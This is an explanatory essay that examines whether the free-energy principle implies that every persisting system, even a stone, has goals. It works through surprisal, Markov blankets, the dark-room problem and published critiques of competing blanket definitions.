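# Whether the free-energy principle attributes goals to every persisting system

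## The free-energy principle and the claim about goals

The free-energy principle is a mathematical account of what a thing must do to last. Karl Friston, a neuroscientist at University College London, has developed it with colleagues since 2006, at first as a theory of the brain. In its general form, it covers any system that has a statistical boundary and stays recognizably itself for some time. According to the principle, such a system behaves as though it were minimizing "surprise", which here means being in a state that is improbable for its kind. Cells and people fit the description. Stones seem to fit it too, since they also last and have surroundings. If avoiding improbable states counts as pursuing something, then a stone has a goal. Whether it does depends on what the terms of the argument mean, and many of them are everyday words with technical meanings.

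### Surprise, belief and free energy

A probability distribution describes how likely a system is to be in each of its possible states. For a quantity that varies smoothly, such as temperature, any exact value has probability zero, so the distribution is described by a probability density, which gives the probability of falling within any range. Measurements of a living human body over many years would show the density concentrated around 37 °C, with very little at 30 or 45. Temperatures near 37 °C belong to the body's characteristic states, the ones it is usually in. If a system's dynamics settle into a distribution that no longer changes with time, that distribution is called its steady-state density.

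Surprisal is the negative logarithm of a state's probability (or density). A state that occurs half the time has a surprisal of 0.69, and one that occurs a thousandth of the time has a surprisal of 6.9. In this literature, "surprise" means surprisal. Da Costa, Parr and colleagues (2020) state in a footnote to *Active inference on discrete state-spaces* that the term does not imply a conscious experience of being surprised.

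Bayesian inference is the rule for revising probabilities given new evidence. De Vries (2026) gives a medical example in *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents*. A disease affects 1 per cent of people, and a test detects 95 per cent of cases but also flags 15 per cent of healthy people. Among 10,000 people, the test will flag 95 who are ill and 1,485 who are not, so a positive result means only about a 6 per cent chance of disease. The 1 per cent is the prior, the belief before the test, and the 6 per cent is the posterior, the belief after it. The prior and the test's error rates form a small generative model, which is a joint probability distribution over hidden causes (ill or well) and the observations they produce (positive or negative).

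With two causes the sum is easy. With many it is hopeless: as de Vries points out, a model with 80 parameters that can each take ten values calls for a sum of 10^80 terms. Statisticians therefore pick a manageable distribution over the hidden causes, the variational density *q*, and adjust it until it comes close to the true posterior. The score they try to lower is the variational free energy:

*F* = −ln *p*(*s*) + KL[ *q*(*η*) ‖ *p*(*η* | *s*) ]

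*s* stands for the observations and *η* for their hidden causes. The first term is the surprisal of the observations under the generative model. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far *q* is from the true posterior; it is zero when the two match and positive otherwise. Free energy is therefore never smaller than surprisal. It is useful because one can calculate it from *q* and the generative model without knowing either term separately.

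In the medical example, a positive result has a probability of 0.158 and so a surprisal of 1.85. A doctor who mistakes the test's 95 per cent detection rate for the chance of disease has a free energy of 4.32. Correcting the belief to 6 per cent reduces the divergence to zero and the free energy to 1.85. Only a different observation could lower it further, such as a negative result, which has a surprisal of 0.17. Free energy can therefore fall through a change in belief, which Friston identifies with perception, or through a change in what one observes, which he identifies with action. The name comes from physics, but *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* (Friston, Da Costa and colleagues, 2022) makes clear that the quantity is not the free energy of thermodynamics.

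### A cell and its four groups of states

To apply this to physical objects as well as doctors, the principle needs a boundary between the object and everything else. *Life as we know it* (Friston, 2013) illustrates this boundary with a single cell. The internal states are the chemistry inside the cell, and the external states are those of the surrounding fluid. Sensory and active states lie between them. The sensory states are the surface of the cell membrane, and the active states are structures such as the actin filaments, protein fibres under the membrane that push and pull on it. The fluid and the cell's interior affect each other only through the membrane and the filaments.

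The sensory and active states together form a Markov blanket, a term from the study of probabilistic networks. A blanket is defined by a statistical property: anyone who knew the exact condition of the membrane and filaments would learn nothing more about the interior from being told what was in the fluid. The literature contains rival definitions, which sometimes differ on which systems have a blanket. *Multiscale integration* simplifies by treating the whole outer membrane as the blanket, which the cell has to keep rebuilding to avoid dissolving into its surroundings.

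Once the blanket is defined, the principle treats the interior of the cell as the counterpart of the doctor's belief. For each state of the blanket, there is a most likely internal state and a probability distribution over what is outside, and one can pair the two. The internal state then "encodes" a variational density about the fluid, roughly as a thermometer reading encodes an estimate of the temperature.

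### From the brain to every "thing"

*A mathematical walkthrough and discussion of the free energy principle* (Millidge, Seth and Buckley, 2021) divides the principle's history into two phases. The first began in 2006 with an informal argument about living things. An animal has to keep its states within narrow bounds, which means keeping its average surprisal low. Because a brain cannot compute surprisal directly, it lowers free energy, which it can compute and which is always at least as large as surprisal. By 2010 Friston was proposing the idea as a common framework for theories of perception, action and learning.

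The second phase began in 2013, when Friston restated the argument for any system of noisy differential equations that has a Markov blanket and settles into stable long-run statistics. He described the earlier reasoning as somewhat tautological, because it held that systems that fail to minimize free energy cannot exist, so those that exist must minimize it. He reversed it, arguing that any system that exists "will appear to minimize free energy". He supported the claim with what he called a heuristic proof and with simulations of a primordial soup, and concluded that lifelike self-organization is almost inevitable wherever forces act over short ranges. He still excluded some systems, writing that a candle flame could not have a Markov blanket because the flux of gas destroys any pattern of molecules almost at once.

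The principle's scope soon grew. Friston (2019), in *A free energy principle for a particular physics*, attempted "a theory of every 'thing'", describing nested Markov blankets from planets to cities to brains to cells and trying to recover quantum, statistical and classical mechanics from the same starting point. Only the last part, on autonomous things whose internal states affect their behaviour, uses the language of belief. By 2022 the guiding question had become "if things exist, what must they do?", and Friston and colleagues called the principle so simple as to be almost tautological. A companion paper, *Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things* (Friston, Da Costa and colleagues, 2022), dropped the requirement of a steady state by assigning probabilities to whole trajectories, and sorted things into kinds according to how much inference one can read into them. *Dynamic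 Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (2025) attributes the "false impression" that flames and travelling waves cannot have a Markov blanket to the usual assumption that blankets are static.

### The principle and the modelling method

Much of the practical work associated with Friston does not depend on the claim about goals. Friston and colleagues compare the free-energy principle to the principle of least action in physics, which does not provide instructions for a particular task such as throwing a ball. The free-energy principle is mathematics, so experiments cannot refute it. To predict what a particular animal or machine will do, a researcher has to specify a generative model for it, and that model can be wrong.

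Active inference, as a method, consists of writing such models. The researcher specifies the hidden states of a task, the observations they produce and the observations the agent favours. The simulated agent then chooses its actions by free energy. Most current versions use expected free energy, a related quantity for scoring future courses of action. Da Costa and colleagues list simulations of navigation, reading, addictive choice and much else. They also warn that Friston's circle uses "active inference" for both the general principle and hypotheses about how brains might carry it out. Here it means only the modelling method.

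The question about stones depends on where the goal comes from, and in an active-inference model the modeller supplies it. The modeller gives the agent what Da Costa and colleagues call an optimism bias, which assigns higher probability to the sensations the agent prefers, and the agent then acts to bring them about. De Vries, who wants to build robots this way, sketches a football player whose preferences favour scoring positions and recovering the ball. The robot would have those preferences because an engineer specified them, and it would keep them however briefly it lasted. De Vries also describes two routes to the method, one through the physics of self-organizing systems and one through probability theory alone, and recommends the second to engineers. Someone who takes that route can still think the claim about stones is absurd.

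Most critics of the principle do not dispute the methods that grew out of it. Millidge and colleagues question the principle's assumptions in a long appendix, but they credit these methods with plausible theories of the brain and effective algorithms for machine learning. When Martin Biehl, Felix Pollock and Ryota Kanai published a mathematical critique of the 2013 argument, *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle* (Friston, Da Costa and Parr, 2020) conceded some of their points and replied that the critique did not affect the principle's applications. That reply was right, but if the applications don't depend on the 2013 argument, their success doesn't support it either. Modellers write the goals into these models by hand, so a model's success is no evidence that persisting things have goals of their own.

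### The argument in five steps

The *Path integrals* paper of Friston and colleagues sets out its derivation as a chain that runs from the definition of a thing to the appearance of preference. Shortened, and with the conclusion stated outright, the argument for goals goes like this:

1. A system that persists has characteristic states, to which it keeps returning.
2. It has a boundary, a Markov blanket, that separates it statistically from its surroundings.
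3. Its internal states encode beliefs about what lies beyond the boundary.
4. Its active states change its situation in ways that lower its surprisal.
5. States of low surprisal are the ones it prefers, so it has a goal, which is to be in them.

Steps 1 and 2 are assumptions about which systems are under discussion. De Vries states them as technical conditions: noisy dynamics, a steady-state density, and a partition into the four groups. These conditions replace the ordinary idea of lasting, and something might last without meeting them. Step 3, by contrast, is an interpretation, and even de Vries, an advocate, grants that it is "not forced by the dynamics themselves".

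A mathematical result supports Step 4. At steady state, the average motion of a system can be split into two parts. One moves towards more probable states and so lowers surprisal. The other, the solenoidal flow, circles among equally probable states and leaves surprisal unchanged. Friston likens the combination to walking up a winding mountain path. Random noise keeps pushing the system back towards less probable states, so the result describes a tendency, and surprisal need not fall at every moment.

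Step 5 is a change of vocabulary. Friston and colleagues equate minimizing the surprise of a state with maximizing its value, on the ground that probable states are by definition characteristic of the thing. Da Costa and colleagues describe the steady-state density, in a parenthesis, as "the agent's preferences". In their reply to Biehl, Friston and colleagues write of "goal states encoded by the steady-state density". Equating the two sounds right for body temperature, because people do make an effort to stay near 37 °C. But a stone's steady-state density is concentrated on lying still. The first four steps don't distinguish a state that a system is usually in from a state that it is trying to be in, and step 5 treats them as the same. The following sections test each step in turn.

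### Three readings of the conclusion

Even someone who accepts all five steps has to decide what "it has a goal" amounts to, and the literature offers three answers.

On the literal reading, the system really has a goal. *Ensoul* (2023), a proposal for growing very low-power intelligent machines, takes the principle to suggest that "the primary goal of every 'thing' is to self-evidence". Self-evidencing, a term from the philosopher Jakob Hohwy, means acting and perceiving to raise the evidence for one's own model, which in the principle's mathematics is the same as lowering surprisal.

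The as-if reading makes a weaker claim, that the system behaves as if it had beliefs and goals, whatever happens inside it. Friston's 2013 phrase "will appear to" fits this reading. So does *On Bayesian Mechanics* (2022), which presents the principle as a way to interpret theories of systems that "look as if they have beliefs".

On the instrumental reading, a goal is part of a modeller's description of a system, and the modeller keeps it if it is useful. *A Rosetta Stone Hypothesis for Neurophenomenology* (2024) comes close to this reading. It holds that a variety of persistent entities "can be described as encoding beliefs", using "belief" only in its statistical sense. It also says that much work remains before anyone can state the exact conditions for the more complex classes of system.

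Free-energy theorists do not always keep to one reading. In their reply to Biehl, Friston and colleagues first say that a thing at steady state "can be construed as" performing inference, and in the next sentence gloss this informally as "anything that exists is actively seeking evidence for its existence". In the "made simpler" paper, Friston and colleagues ask whether the talk of inference is mere "teleological window-dressing", and answer that a formal link to Bayesian filtering, an engineering technique for tracking hidden quantities, takes them beyond as-if arguments. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024) works out when an observer may credit a system with beliefs and goals on the strength of its outward behaviour. It allows every assignment that fits, including ones on which the system is badly wrong about where it is. By contrast, free-energy theorists tend to look for a single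 privileged assignment tied to the system's actual surroundings, which is more than a purely instrumental reading would need.

Whether the stone has a goal depends largely on how the argument is read. Read literally, the argument gives the stone a goal whether or not anyone is there to describe it, and a hiker who kicks it downhill has frustrated that goal. The claim that the stone behaves as if it had a goal may well be true, but it is trivial, since a thing whose goal was to lie still would also lie still. A modeller who credits the stone with a goal can predict nothing about it beyond what its weight and the slope of the hill already determine.

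## How persistence is turned into preference

Steps 4 and 5 of the argument go from the claim that a system persists to the claim that it has preferences. The algebra behind step 4 is correct for the systems it covers, and an example with a single variable can show how it works.

### From drift to cost

Many quantities change for two reasons at once: a regular push, which depends on the current value, and random jolts. Physicists write the change over a short time as

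d*x* = *f*(*x*) d*t* + noise

where *f*, the drift, is the regular push. A number *D* measures the strength of the noise. The drift gathers the quantity towards some values and the noise scatters it again. Once the two balance, the system has reached its steady-state density *p*. For a single variable the balance is *f*(*x*) *p*(*x*) = *D* d*p*/d*x*, and dividing both sides by *p*(*x*) gives

*f*(*x*) = *D* d/d*x* ln *p*(*x*)

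The drift equals *D* times the slope of the log of the density *p*, so it always points towards more probable values. Since surprisal is −ln *p*, these values have lower surprisal.

Body temperature can serve as an illustration, with invented numbers. Let

d*x* = −0.5(*x* − 37) d*t* + noise, with *D* = 0.5

The steady-state density is then a bell curve centred on 37 °C with a variance of 1. Surprisal is 0.92 nats at 37 and 2.92 at 39 (a nat is the unit for natural logarithms). At 39 the log density has a slope of −2, and *D* times that is −1. The drift at 39, calculated directly from the equation, is also −0.5 × 2 = −1.

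One works out the density from the drift and the noise, then rewrites the drift in terms of that density. The density therefore does not cause the system's motion. For example, a body temperature of 39°C falls because the body is losing heat faster than it makes it.

The next step is to treat surprisal as cost. Ordinary decision theory keeps costs and probabilities separate: a farmer can expect drought and want rain. In the *Path integrals* paper, Friston and colleagues use one quantity for both, so the improbability of a sensation is also its cost to the thing that senses it. In the illustration, a temperature of 39 has a cost two nats higher than 37. Hohwy (2020) explains the reason for this in *Self-supervision, normativity and the free energy principle*. Someone who sees only an agent's behaviour cannot tell its expectations from its wants, because different pairings of the two produce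 the same behaviour. Active inference removes the ambiguity by treating them as the same thing, which is convenient for a modeller, although the farmer still has an expectation and a separate want.

Cost in this sense also depends on the noise. If the noise doubles while the drift stays the same, the variance rises to 2, and the extra cost of being at 39 falls from two nats to one. The body returns to 37 as strongly as before, but by this measure its preference for 37 over 39 is half as strong.

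### The same equation for a stone

The same equation describes a stone settling to room temperature if 37°C is replaced with 20°C. The stone's surprisal is 0.92 nats at 20°C and 2.92 nats at 22°C, and its temperature drifts toward higher log density, as the body's does. Anyone who concludes from the equation that the body prefers 37°C would also have to conclude that the stone prefers 20°C.

As with the stone on the hillside, "prefers" adds nothing to the physics, which here is that heat flows from warmer things to cooler ones. In a room at 10 °C the stone will settle at 10 °C, so its supposed preference changes with the thermostat setting. A human body in the same room will stay near 37 °C by shivering, narrowing the blood vessels in the skin, or putting on a coat. Saying that the body "prefers 37" is useful because it predicts that the body will return to 37 °C in new circumstances and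 by various means. That prediction depends on facts that the equation leaves out, such as the room temperature and the coat.

The British cybernetician W. Ross Ashby noticed the same similarity decades earlier but drew the opposite conclusion. Kathryn Nave recounts in *Every body's gotta eat* (2022) that Ashby equated survival with the stability of a few essential variables. He held that a pendulum coming to rest "selects" its resting point in the same sense that an animal does, only on a smaller scale. He wanted to remove purpose from biology. Nave argues that Friston adopted the analysis but kept the language of purpose, so free-energy theorists must either treat goals as a convenient way of talking or accept a mathematical kind of animism. The equation is equally compatible with Ashby's conclusion and Friston's.

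A single temperature can only go up or down, so the example has no solenoidal flow. With two or more variables there can be one, because the steady state requires only that as much probability flows into every region as flows out of it. When the noise and the circulation have the same strength everywhere, the drift becomes

*f* = (Γ − *Q*) ∇ ln *p*

Here ∇ ln *p* is the direction in which log probability rises fastest, and Γ is the strength of the noise. *Q* produces the solenoidal part, which Millidge and colleagues explain runs at right angles to that direction. Nave's examples are a planet's orbit and the daily rhythm of body temperature, which passes through a series of equally viable values. Surprisal is constant around such a loop, so a preference for low surprisal cannot explain why an animal sleeps at night and eats in the morning rather than the equally probable reverse. Friston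 suggested in 2013 that this circling might be the key to what distinguishes living things, but Nave replies that the nonliving water cycle does it too.

A further result, the free energy lemma, extends this rewriting to a system's internal states and gives rise to the talk of beliefs.

### Self-evidencing and a chronic fever

Hohwy uses the idea of evidence to get from existence to preference. If a system has innumerable possible states but keeps to states 17 to 21, it will hardly ever be in state 87, and for Hohwy this is part of what it means for such a system to exist. The states it keeps to define a model of what kind of thing it is. Each unsurprising sensation is evidence for that model in the ordinary statistical sense, because the sensation was highly probable under the model. The system is therefore "self-evidencing", meaning that by staying in states 17 to 21 it produces evidence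 for the model that those states define.

Hohwy then argues that self-evidencing yields norms. A causal account describes what a system would do, whereas a norm sets out what it should do and applies only if the system can get things wrong. Hohwy connects the two through Bayes' rule, which prescribes how to weigh new evidence against prior belief. A system that minimizes free energy approximates Bayesian inference in the long run, so what it would do comes close, on average, to what it should do. It can still make mistakes, such as taking a sheep for a dog, because free energy has to fall only on average. One might object that "minimize free energy" is itself a rule that needs justification. Hohwy answers that, for these systems, following the rule is the same thing as existing. He confines the argument to the kinds of system for which people already discuss norms, so it does not cover the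 stone.

Suppose a patient has had a fever for two years. Her temperature varies around 39, so 39 replaces 37 in the equation. Her surprisal is now lowest at 39, and a drug that brings her down to 37 raises it by two nats. By step 5 she prefers the fever, even though she wants to get well. Using the temperature her body defends instead of its usual temperature gives the same result, because in a fever the brain raises the defended temperature, and she will shiver at 37 until she is back at 39.

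Hohwy's norm, Bayes' rule, governs how a system weighs evidence, so it does not identify what is wrong with a patient who has a chronic fever. Her body may be weighing the evidence about its own temperature perfectly well, and the rule does not make 39°C worse than 37°C. Hohwy raises a similar problem when he asks what fact about an organism makes one heart rate its set point and rules out a belief that also covers higher rates. His answer relies on the model that the organism comes to approximate, but that model is itself in dispute in the case of a chronic fever.

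A defender could reply that 39°C is rare over the history of the species, and that evolution has given humans bodies that regulate their temperature around 37°C. This gives the right verdict on the fever, but it relies on the species' density, while the result in step 4 concerns the patient's own steady-state density. Her temperature is moving towards values that are more probable under her own density, which takes it further from the peak of the species' density. Being common in the species is also not a very good standard of health, since most adults have had tooth decay.

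Another defence is that a fever threatens survival. Some fevers do, but a patient can live for decades with a mild one. The philosopher Colin Klein (2018), in *What do predictive coders want?*, points out more generally that existing is different from being well adapted. If a change in the environment makes an animal sterile, the animal becomes badly adapted but continues to exist.

### Is the principle a tautology?

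A blunter objection is that the whole argument is a tautology. If a system's preferred states are defined as the ones it usually occupies, then "systems seek their preferred states" means only that systems are usually in the states they usually occupy.

Friston concedes much of this. In *Free-energy minimization and the dark-room problem* (2012), a dialogue with Thornton and Clark in which he speaks as a physicist, he calls a principle of minimum surprise "a tautological truism". He compares it to natural selection, where a creature is here because it is fit and fit because it is here. He maintains that the free-energy principle goes further because it explains how the truism comes about. To keep its free energy low, a creature has to perform some sort of perceptual inference. Klein accepts that adaptive agents have to perceive, but considers this uncontroversial. He remarks that Leibniz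 was probably the last major philosopher to deny that adaptive action needs causal contact with the world.

Nave finds a substantive claim behind the truism. Because surprisal comes in degrees, the claim can be that an organism varies in its condition, keeps returning to a small set of familiar states, and tends to avoid unfamiliar ones. This claim is worth discussing because it could be false, but for the same reason free-energy theorists who assert it can't defend it as a tautology.

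Hohwy, like Friston, relies on a comparison with the principle of least action to defend the free-energy principle. Physicists apply least action where it fits, and an object that did not conform to it would not refute it. Hohwy holds that tests apply to more specific theories, such as the theory that the brain works by passing prediction errors upwards through a hierarchy.

The comparison with least action is a fair answer to the charge that nobody can test the free-energy principle, but it does not support step 5. A thrown ball conforms to the principle of least action, yet physicists do not infer that it prefers its parabola. Hohwy himself says that a projectile does not compute its path in any sense of the word. Klein (2020), in *Predictive Processing*, adds that describing a phenomenon in exact mathematics does not show that one has found its mechanism. If the comparison holds, it counts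 against reading the low-surprisal states as wanted.

### The dark room

If every creature aims to avoid surprise, it ought to find a dark, quiet room and stay there, but most animals don't. In the 2012 dialogue, Chris Thornton presents this as a dilemma. If surprise depends only on how often raw sensations occur, the dark room is the best place to be, and the theory predicts absurd behaviour. If surprise instead depends on the agent's own interpretation of the world, and that interpretation can be anything, then any behaviour reduces surprise under some interpretation, and the theory is true by definition.

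Friston's reply distinguishes the average surprisal of sensations alone, *H*(*s*), which is low in a dark room, from the average surprisal given a model, *H*(*s*|*m*), which depends on what the agent expects. A football fan who finds the ground empty receives very little stimulation but is still surprised. Animals that evolved in a changing world will find a dark room surprising and leave it, while cave-dwelling species, which evolved to expect the dark, will stay. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* calls the whole problem a misapprehension about the word "surprise".

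The reply answers the objection, but it changes what *p* stands for. In step 4, *p* was the density of the states a system actually occupies. In the reply, it is a set of expectations the agent already has. A prisoner who has spent thirty years in a dark cell has darkness as a characteristic state, yet will walk out if someone opens the door. Friston can account for that only by assuming the prisoner has a model in which darkness is still improbable. The case of the fever patient required the same kind of assumption. In both cases the usual state differs from the preferred state, contrary to the claim in step 5 that they are identical.

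The origin of the model then matters. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* gives an aversion to dehydration as an example of an innate prior belief. But an aversion is already a preference, so a theory that starts with one has not derived it from persistence.

Thornton makes a similar point with four imaginary robots that film football matches. All of them minimize surprise, and they differ only in how they assign probabilities. Each one sees a pink blob in the corner of its image:

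- MIN1 judges colours by what objects in a stadium usually look like. It moves about to sharpen the edge of the blob and crashes into a barrier.
- MIN2 finds an image made of blobs unsurprising and does nothing.
- MIN3 expects texture, and wanders off until it finds a tartan flag in a back room.
- MIN4 understands the world much as people do, recognizes a pink elephant on the pitch, and flees.

Friston answers that for any given environment, only one model has the lowest average free energy, and that selection would favour the robot that has it. Andy Clark, who is sympathetic to the principle, objects that someone must first specify the robot's job and the period over which to average, and that a single wood supports many species that live in quite different ways. Friston replies that the job is to minimize free energy over time, "nothing more, and nothing less". But a robot's free energy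 depends on its model, so this reply does not imply that MIN3 should stop looking at the flag.

The argument resumed in 2020 in an exchange of letters, this time about human motives. In *Controlled Optimism*, Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark argue that the predictions that drive action are optimistic. A hungry animal predicts a normal level of blood sugar, detects that the level is lower, and eats to make the prediction come true. They see no essential difference between a goal and a prediction. A prediction works as a goal because of its precision, the confidence the system places in it. In a hunger striker, social or ideological expectations have temporarily gained more precision than bodily ones.

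The psychologists Sun and Firestone, in *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain*, object that a prediction is optimistic only relative to what someone wants. An optimistic ascetic looks forward to a day of solitary meditation, while other people look forward to a feast. They also extend the dark-room thought experiment to a "Homeostatic Room", which has a drip, a thermostat and anything else needed to keep every bodily variable in its proper range, and they doubt that anyone would stay there. Their strongest example is a pessimistic prediction, in which someone who expects to drink too much on a night out may bring less cash and ask friends to keep watch. If predictions work as goals, that expectation should instead lead the person to drink too much.

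Defenders could say that this prediction has too little precision to drive action, so it remains a forecast. Something then has to determine which predictions act as goals. Van de Cruys and colleagues name several sources of precision, including innate settings, habit, and learning from parents and peers. These are sensible suggestions, and they are the ordinary reasons why particular creatures come to want particular things. They also say in their letter that the theory becomes highly testable once a researcher has specified the organism, its niche and its initial expectations. That may well be right, but in specifying these the researcher has already put in most of what the organism wants.

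### Organisms that keep changing

Nave denies that organisms have a fixed set of characteristic states, which has been granted so far. Friston's earlier papers required ergodicity, a condition under which a system sooner or later visits every state open to it and its starting point ceases to matter. Nave objects by citing the biologist Stuart Kauffman, who estimates that making every possible protein of 200 amino acids just once would take 10^39 times the present age of the universe. Living things have explored only a tiny fraction of what is possible, and which fraction depends on their history. Later papers dropped ergodicity and required only a steady state.

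Nave's main objection applies to the steady state as well. A steady-state density exists only if the chance of finding the organism in each state stays the same throughout its life. But organisms grow, develop and metamorphose, and they must keep replacing the material they consist of or fall apart. Nave argues that the range of things they can do also changes, in ways nobody could list in advance, so no fixed set of equations can describe a whole life.

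People often want things that have never happened to them, which is a problem for equating preferred states with frequently occupied ones. Nave mentions her own striving to finish her thesis. A doctoral student has never been in the state of having finished one, so ranking states by how often the student has occupied them puts that state last. A child learning to walk is also working toward a state they have never been in. One can reply that a steady state is only an approximation that holds for limited periods. That approximation is reasonable for body temperature over a week but not much use over a childhood or a career.

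The path-based version of the principle removes part of the difficulty. Friston and colleagues assign surprisal to a whole trajectory, where it measures how far noise has pushed the system away from its drift. The most probable path is the one with no push, and they write that such paths can be read as "the preferred trajectories that characterise a system". In the temperature illustration, a body that starts at 39 will most probably be at 38.2 after one unit of time and at 37.7 after two. Staying at 39 for the first unit would take a steady push from the noise, which would add half a nat of surprisal. The stone, starting at 22, will most probably be at 21.2 after one unit and at 20.7 after two.

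Growth is no longer a problem in principle, since a child's most probable path can pass through each height only once. Nave's stronger claim still stands, because Friston and colleagues assume that the drift stays the same over the period they study, and they choose periods short enough to make that plausible. If an organism's rules of change are themselves changing, the method can describe it only for a while, and then a new drift is needed.

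Dropping the steady state also weakens the link between preference and persistence. When the preferred states were the ones the system usually occupied, they were at least states in which it survived. A most probable path, however, follows the drift wherever it leads. It can take a stone on a crumbling ledge to the bottom of the cliff, or a patient with an untreated fatal infection through a steady decline, each day of which lies on the "preferred" trajectory. One could call a path "preferred" only if the system survives on it, but survival would then be a standard from outside the mathematics.

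## Competing definitions of a Markov blanket

The stone and the feverish patient have obvious boundaries, so it was clear whose temperature was meant. Step 2 of the argument requires every system to have a boundary, which a Markov blanket is meant to provide. Free-energy theorists have defined "Markov blanket" in at least four ways since 2013.

### Pearl's blankets

The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced Markov blankets in 1988, for networks in which arrows show which variables depend directly on which others. *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues, 2022) adapts one of his examples. Movement by a burglar or a neighbour's cat can set off a house alarm, and so can a power surge. Two neighbours, Gloria and John, have promised to phone the owner if they hear the alarm, but John has tinnitus and sometimes phones when it is silent.

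The Markov blanket of John's call consists of two variables: whether the alarm is ringing and how bad his tinnitus is. Once these are known, information about the cat, the surge or Gloria does not improve a prediction of whether he will phone.

A variable's blanket consists of its parents (the variables that directly affect it), its children (those it directly affects) and its children's other parents. For movement in the house, the parents are the burglar and the cat, the child is the alarm, and the alarm's other parent is the surge. The surge doesn't affect movement, but it belongs in the blanket because a ringing alarm is weaker evidence of movement just after a surge.

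Blankets of this kind reduce computation because a program that estimates one variable can ignore everything outside that variable's blanket. Every variable in the network, including John's phone call, has a blanket.

### Four definitions for systems that change

Pearl's rule about parents and children doesn't apply directly to an animal, because influence runs in a loop that the alarm network lacks: the animal moves its eyes, sees something new and moves them again. Free-energy theorists have used several replacements for the rule. Below, *η* stands for the external states, *s* for the sensory states, *a* for the active states and *μ* for the internal states.

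1. No direct coupling (Friston, 2013). The rates at which *η* and *s* change may depend on *η*, *s* and *a*, but not on *μ*. The rates at which *a* and *μ* change may depend on *s*, *a* and *μ*, but not on *η*.
2. Independence at steady state (Friston, 2019). In the steady-state density, *p*(*η*, *μ* | *s*, *a*) = *p*(*η* | *s*, *a*) *p*(*μ* | *s*, *a*). This is the property of the cell's membrane and filaments, taken at a single moment.
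3. Limits on solenoidal flow, added to one or both of the above. The strictest version allows circulation within each of the four groups but none between them.
4. Independence of paths, which Friston and colleagues use in the *Path integrals* paper. Given the whole history of the blanket, the history of the inside is independent of the history of the outside.

Suppose two people communicate only by passing notes through a slot in a door. Neither affects the other except through the slot, so the first definition is satisfied. The second is not, because someone who finds the slot empty now can still learn what one person knows by questioning the other, since both remember the same notes. Someone with a complete record of the notes would learn nothing more about one person by questioning the other, so the fourth definition is satisfied, provided the two had nothing in common beforehand.

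The probability of a whole path is the product of the probabilities of many short steps. If the inside and outside are not directly coupled, and the noise in each variable is independent, each factor in the product involves the blanket and only one of the other two. The product therefore splits into one part for the blanket and the outside and another for the blanket and the inside. This argument fails for a snapshot, which leaves out the blanket's earlier states.

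### A system with no direct coupling and no blanket

Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2021), in *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, proved that neither of the first two definitions implies the other. Their first counterexample has one variable in each group, and the noise is equally strong in all four variables. Each row below gives the influences on one variable's rate of change.

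| Rate of change of | from external | from sensory | from active | from internal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| external | −1 | −2/3 | −2/3 | 0 |
| sensory | −2/3 | −1 | −2/3 | 0 |
| active | 0 | −2/3 | −1 | −2/3 |
| internal | 0 | −2/3 | −2/3 | −1 |

The top row, for example, means that d*η* = (−*η* − ⅔*s* − ⅔*a*) d*t* + noise. The four zeros are where the first definition requires them.

This system settles into a bell curve in four dimensions, with a density proportional to exp(−½ *x*ᵀ*Ux*), where *x* lists the four variables. The matrix *U*, multiplied by 255 to clear the fractions, is:

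| | external | sensory | active | internal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| external | 236 | 127 | 93 | −36 |
| sensory | 127 | 274 | 206 | 93 |
| active | 93 | 206 | 274 | 127 |
| internal | −36 | 93 | 127 | 236 |

In a bell curve of this kind, two variables are independent given all the others exactly when their entry in *U* is zero. The entry for the external and internal states is −36, so they still have a correlation of 36/236, or about 0.15, when the sensory and active states are held fixed. The system therefore has a blanket under the 2013 definition but not under the 2019 one. This case is not unusual, since Biehl and colleagues found independence only at isolated values when they varied one of the coupling strengths.

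Their second counterexample is the reverse case. They replaced each −2/3 with −1/2 and each of the four zeros with a number *c*, so that inside and outside now affect each other directly. They then chose *c*, about −0.08, to make the corner entry of *U* zero. At that value, the direct influence exactly cancels the dependence that runs through the blanket. A membrane like this would leak, yet it would be a perfect blanket by the second definition.

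A general claim that one definition implies the other would have to hold for linear systems, so the two linear examples are enough to refute it, even though real cells are not linear. According to Biehl and colleagues, Friston made such a claim in his 2019 monograph.

### Sensory states that cannot reach the inside

For linear systems, the first definition implies the second under the strict limits on solenoidal flow, which allow no circulation between one group and another. But these limits also have the unwelcome effect of ruling out one-way direct influence. Biehl and colleagues show that without circulation between two groups, either each directly influences the other or neither does.

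The first definition forbids internal states from directly influencing sensory ones. Under the strict limits, sensory states then cannot directly influence internal ones either. For the same reason, active states lose their direct influence on the outside world. What remains is a chain:

external ↔ sensory ↔ active ↔ internal

In a person arranged like this, signals from the eyes would reach the brain only through the muscles, and the muscles would affect the world only through the eyes. Biehl and colleagues doubt that "sensory" and "active" still fit.

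Friston and colleagues replied in 2020 to a first draft of the critique. They accept as "generally true" that neither definition implies the other, but answer that the principle applies only where both hold. They admit that early papers did not make this explicit, and find much of the critique "completely understandable in light of this omission". They also say that the 2019 monograph contains at least one technical error.

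Friston and colleagues do not accept that the chain is the general case. In their account, circulation has to vanish only between external and sensory states on one side and active and internal states on the other. It may still link external with sensory states, as when an eardrum vibrates with the air, or active with internal states, as in the nervous system rhythms that drive breathing. Circulation between active and internal states lets sensory states influence internal ones directly without any influence in return. They think the chain itself may be common where forces act only over short distances, and give a simple cell as an example.

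This answers the objection about eyes and muscles, but it makes the principle narrower. A system now has to satisfy both definitions and two further conditions: active states must be independent of external ones, and sensory states of internal ones, once the remaining states are known. Biehl and colleagues constructed a system that satisfies both definitions and fails these extra conditions, and Friston and colleagues set it aside as an interesting exception. So having a boundary, even one that meets the definitions of 2013 and 2019 together, is not enough. Someone who wants to apply the principle to a cell or a stone has to show that it belongs to the narrower class. (Biehl and colleagues also attack the free energy lemma, on which step 3 depends.)

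### Boundaries in models and boundaries in the world

Even with a settled definition, it would remain unclear whether the blanket belongs to a thing or to someone's description of it. Bruineberg and colleagues distinguish a "Pearl blanket", which is part of a model and helps its user draw inferences, from a "Friston blanket", which is supposed to be a real boundary between a system and its surroundings. They compare the first to a contour line, which is on the map but not on the hillside, and the second to a river. They object that free-energy theorists often rely on the scientific credibility of Pearl blankets to support claims about Friston blankets.

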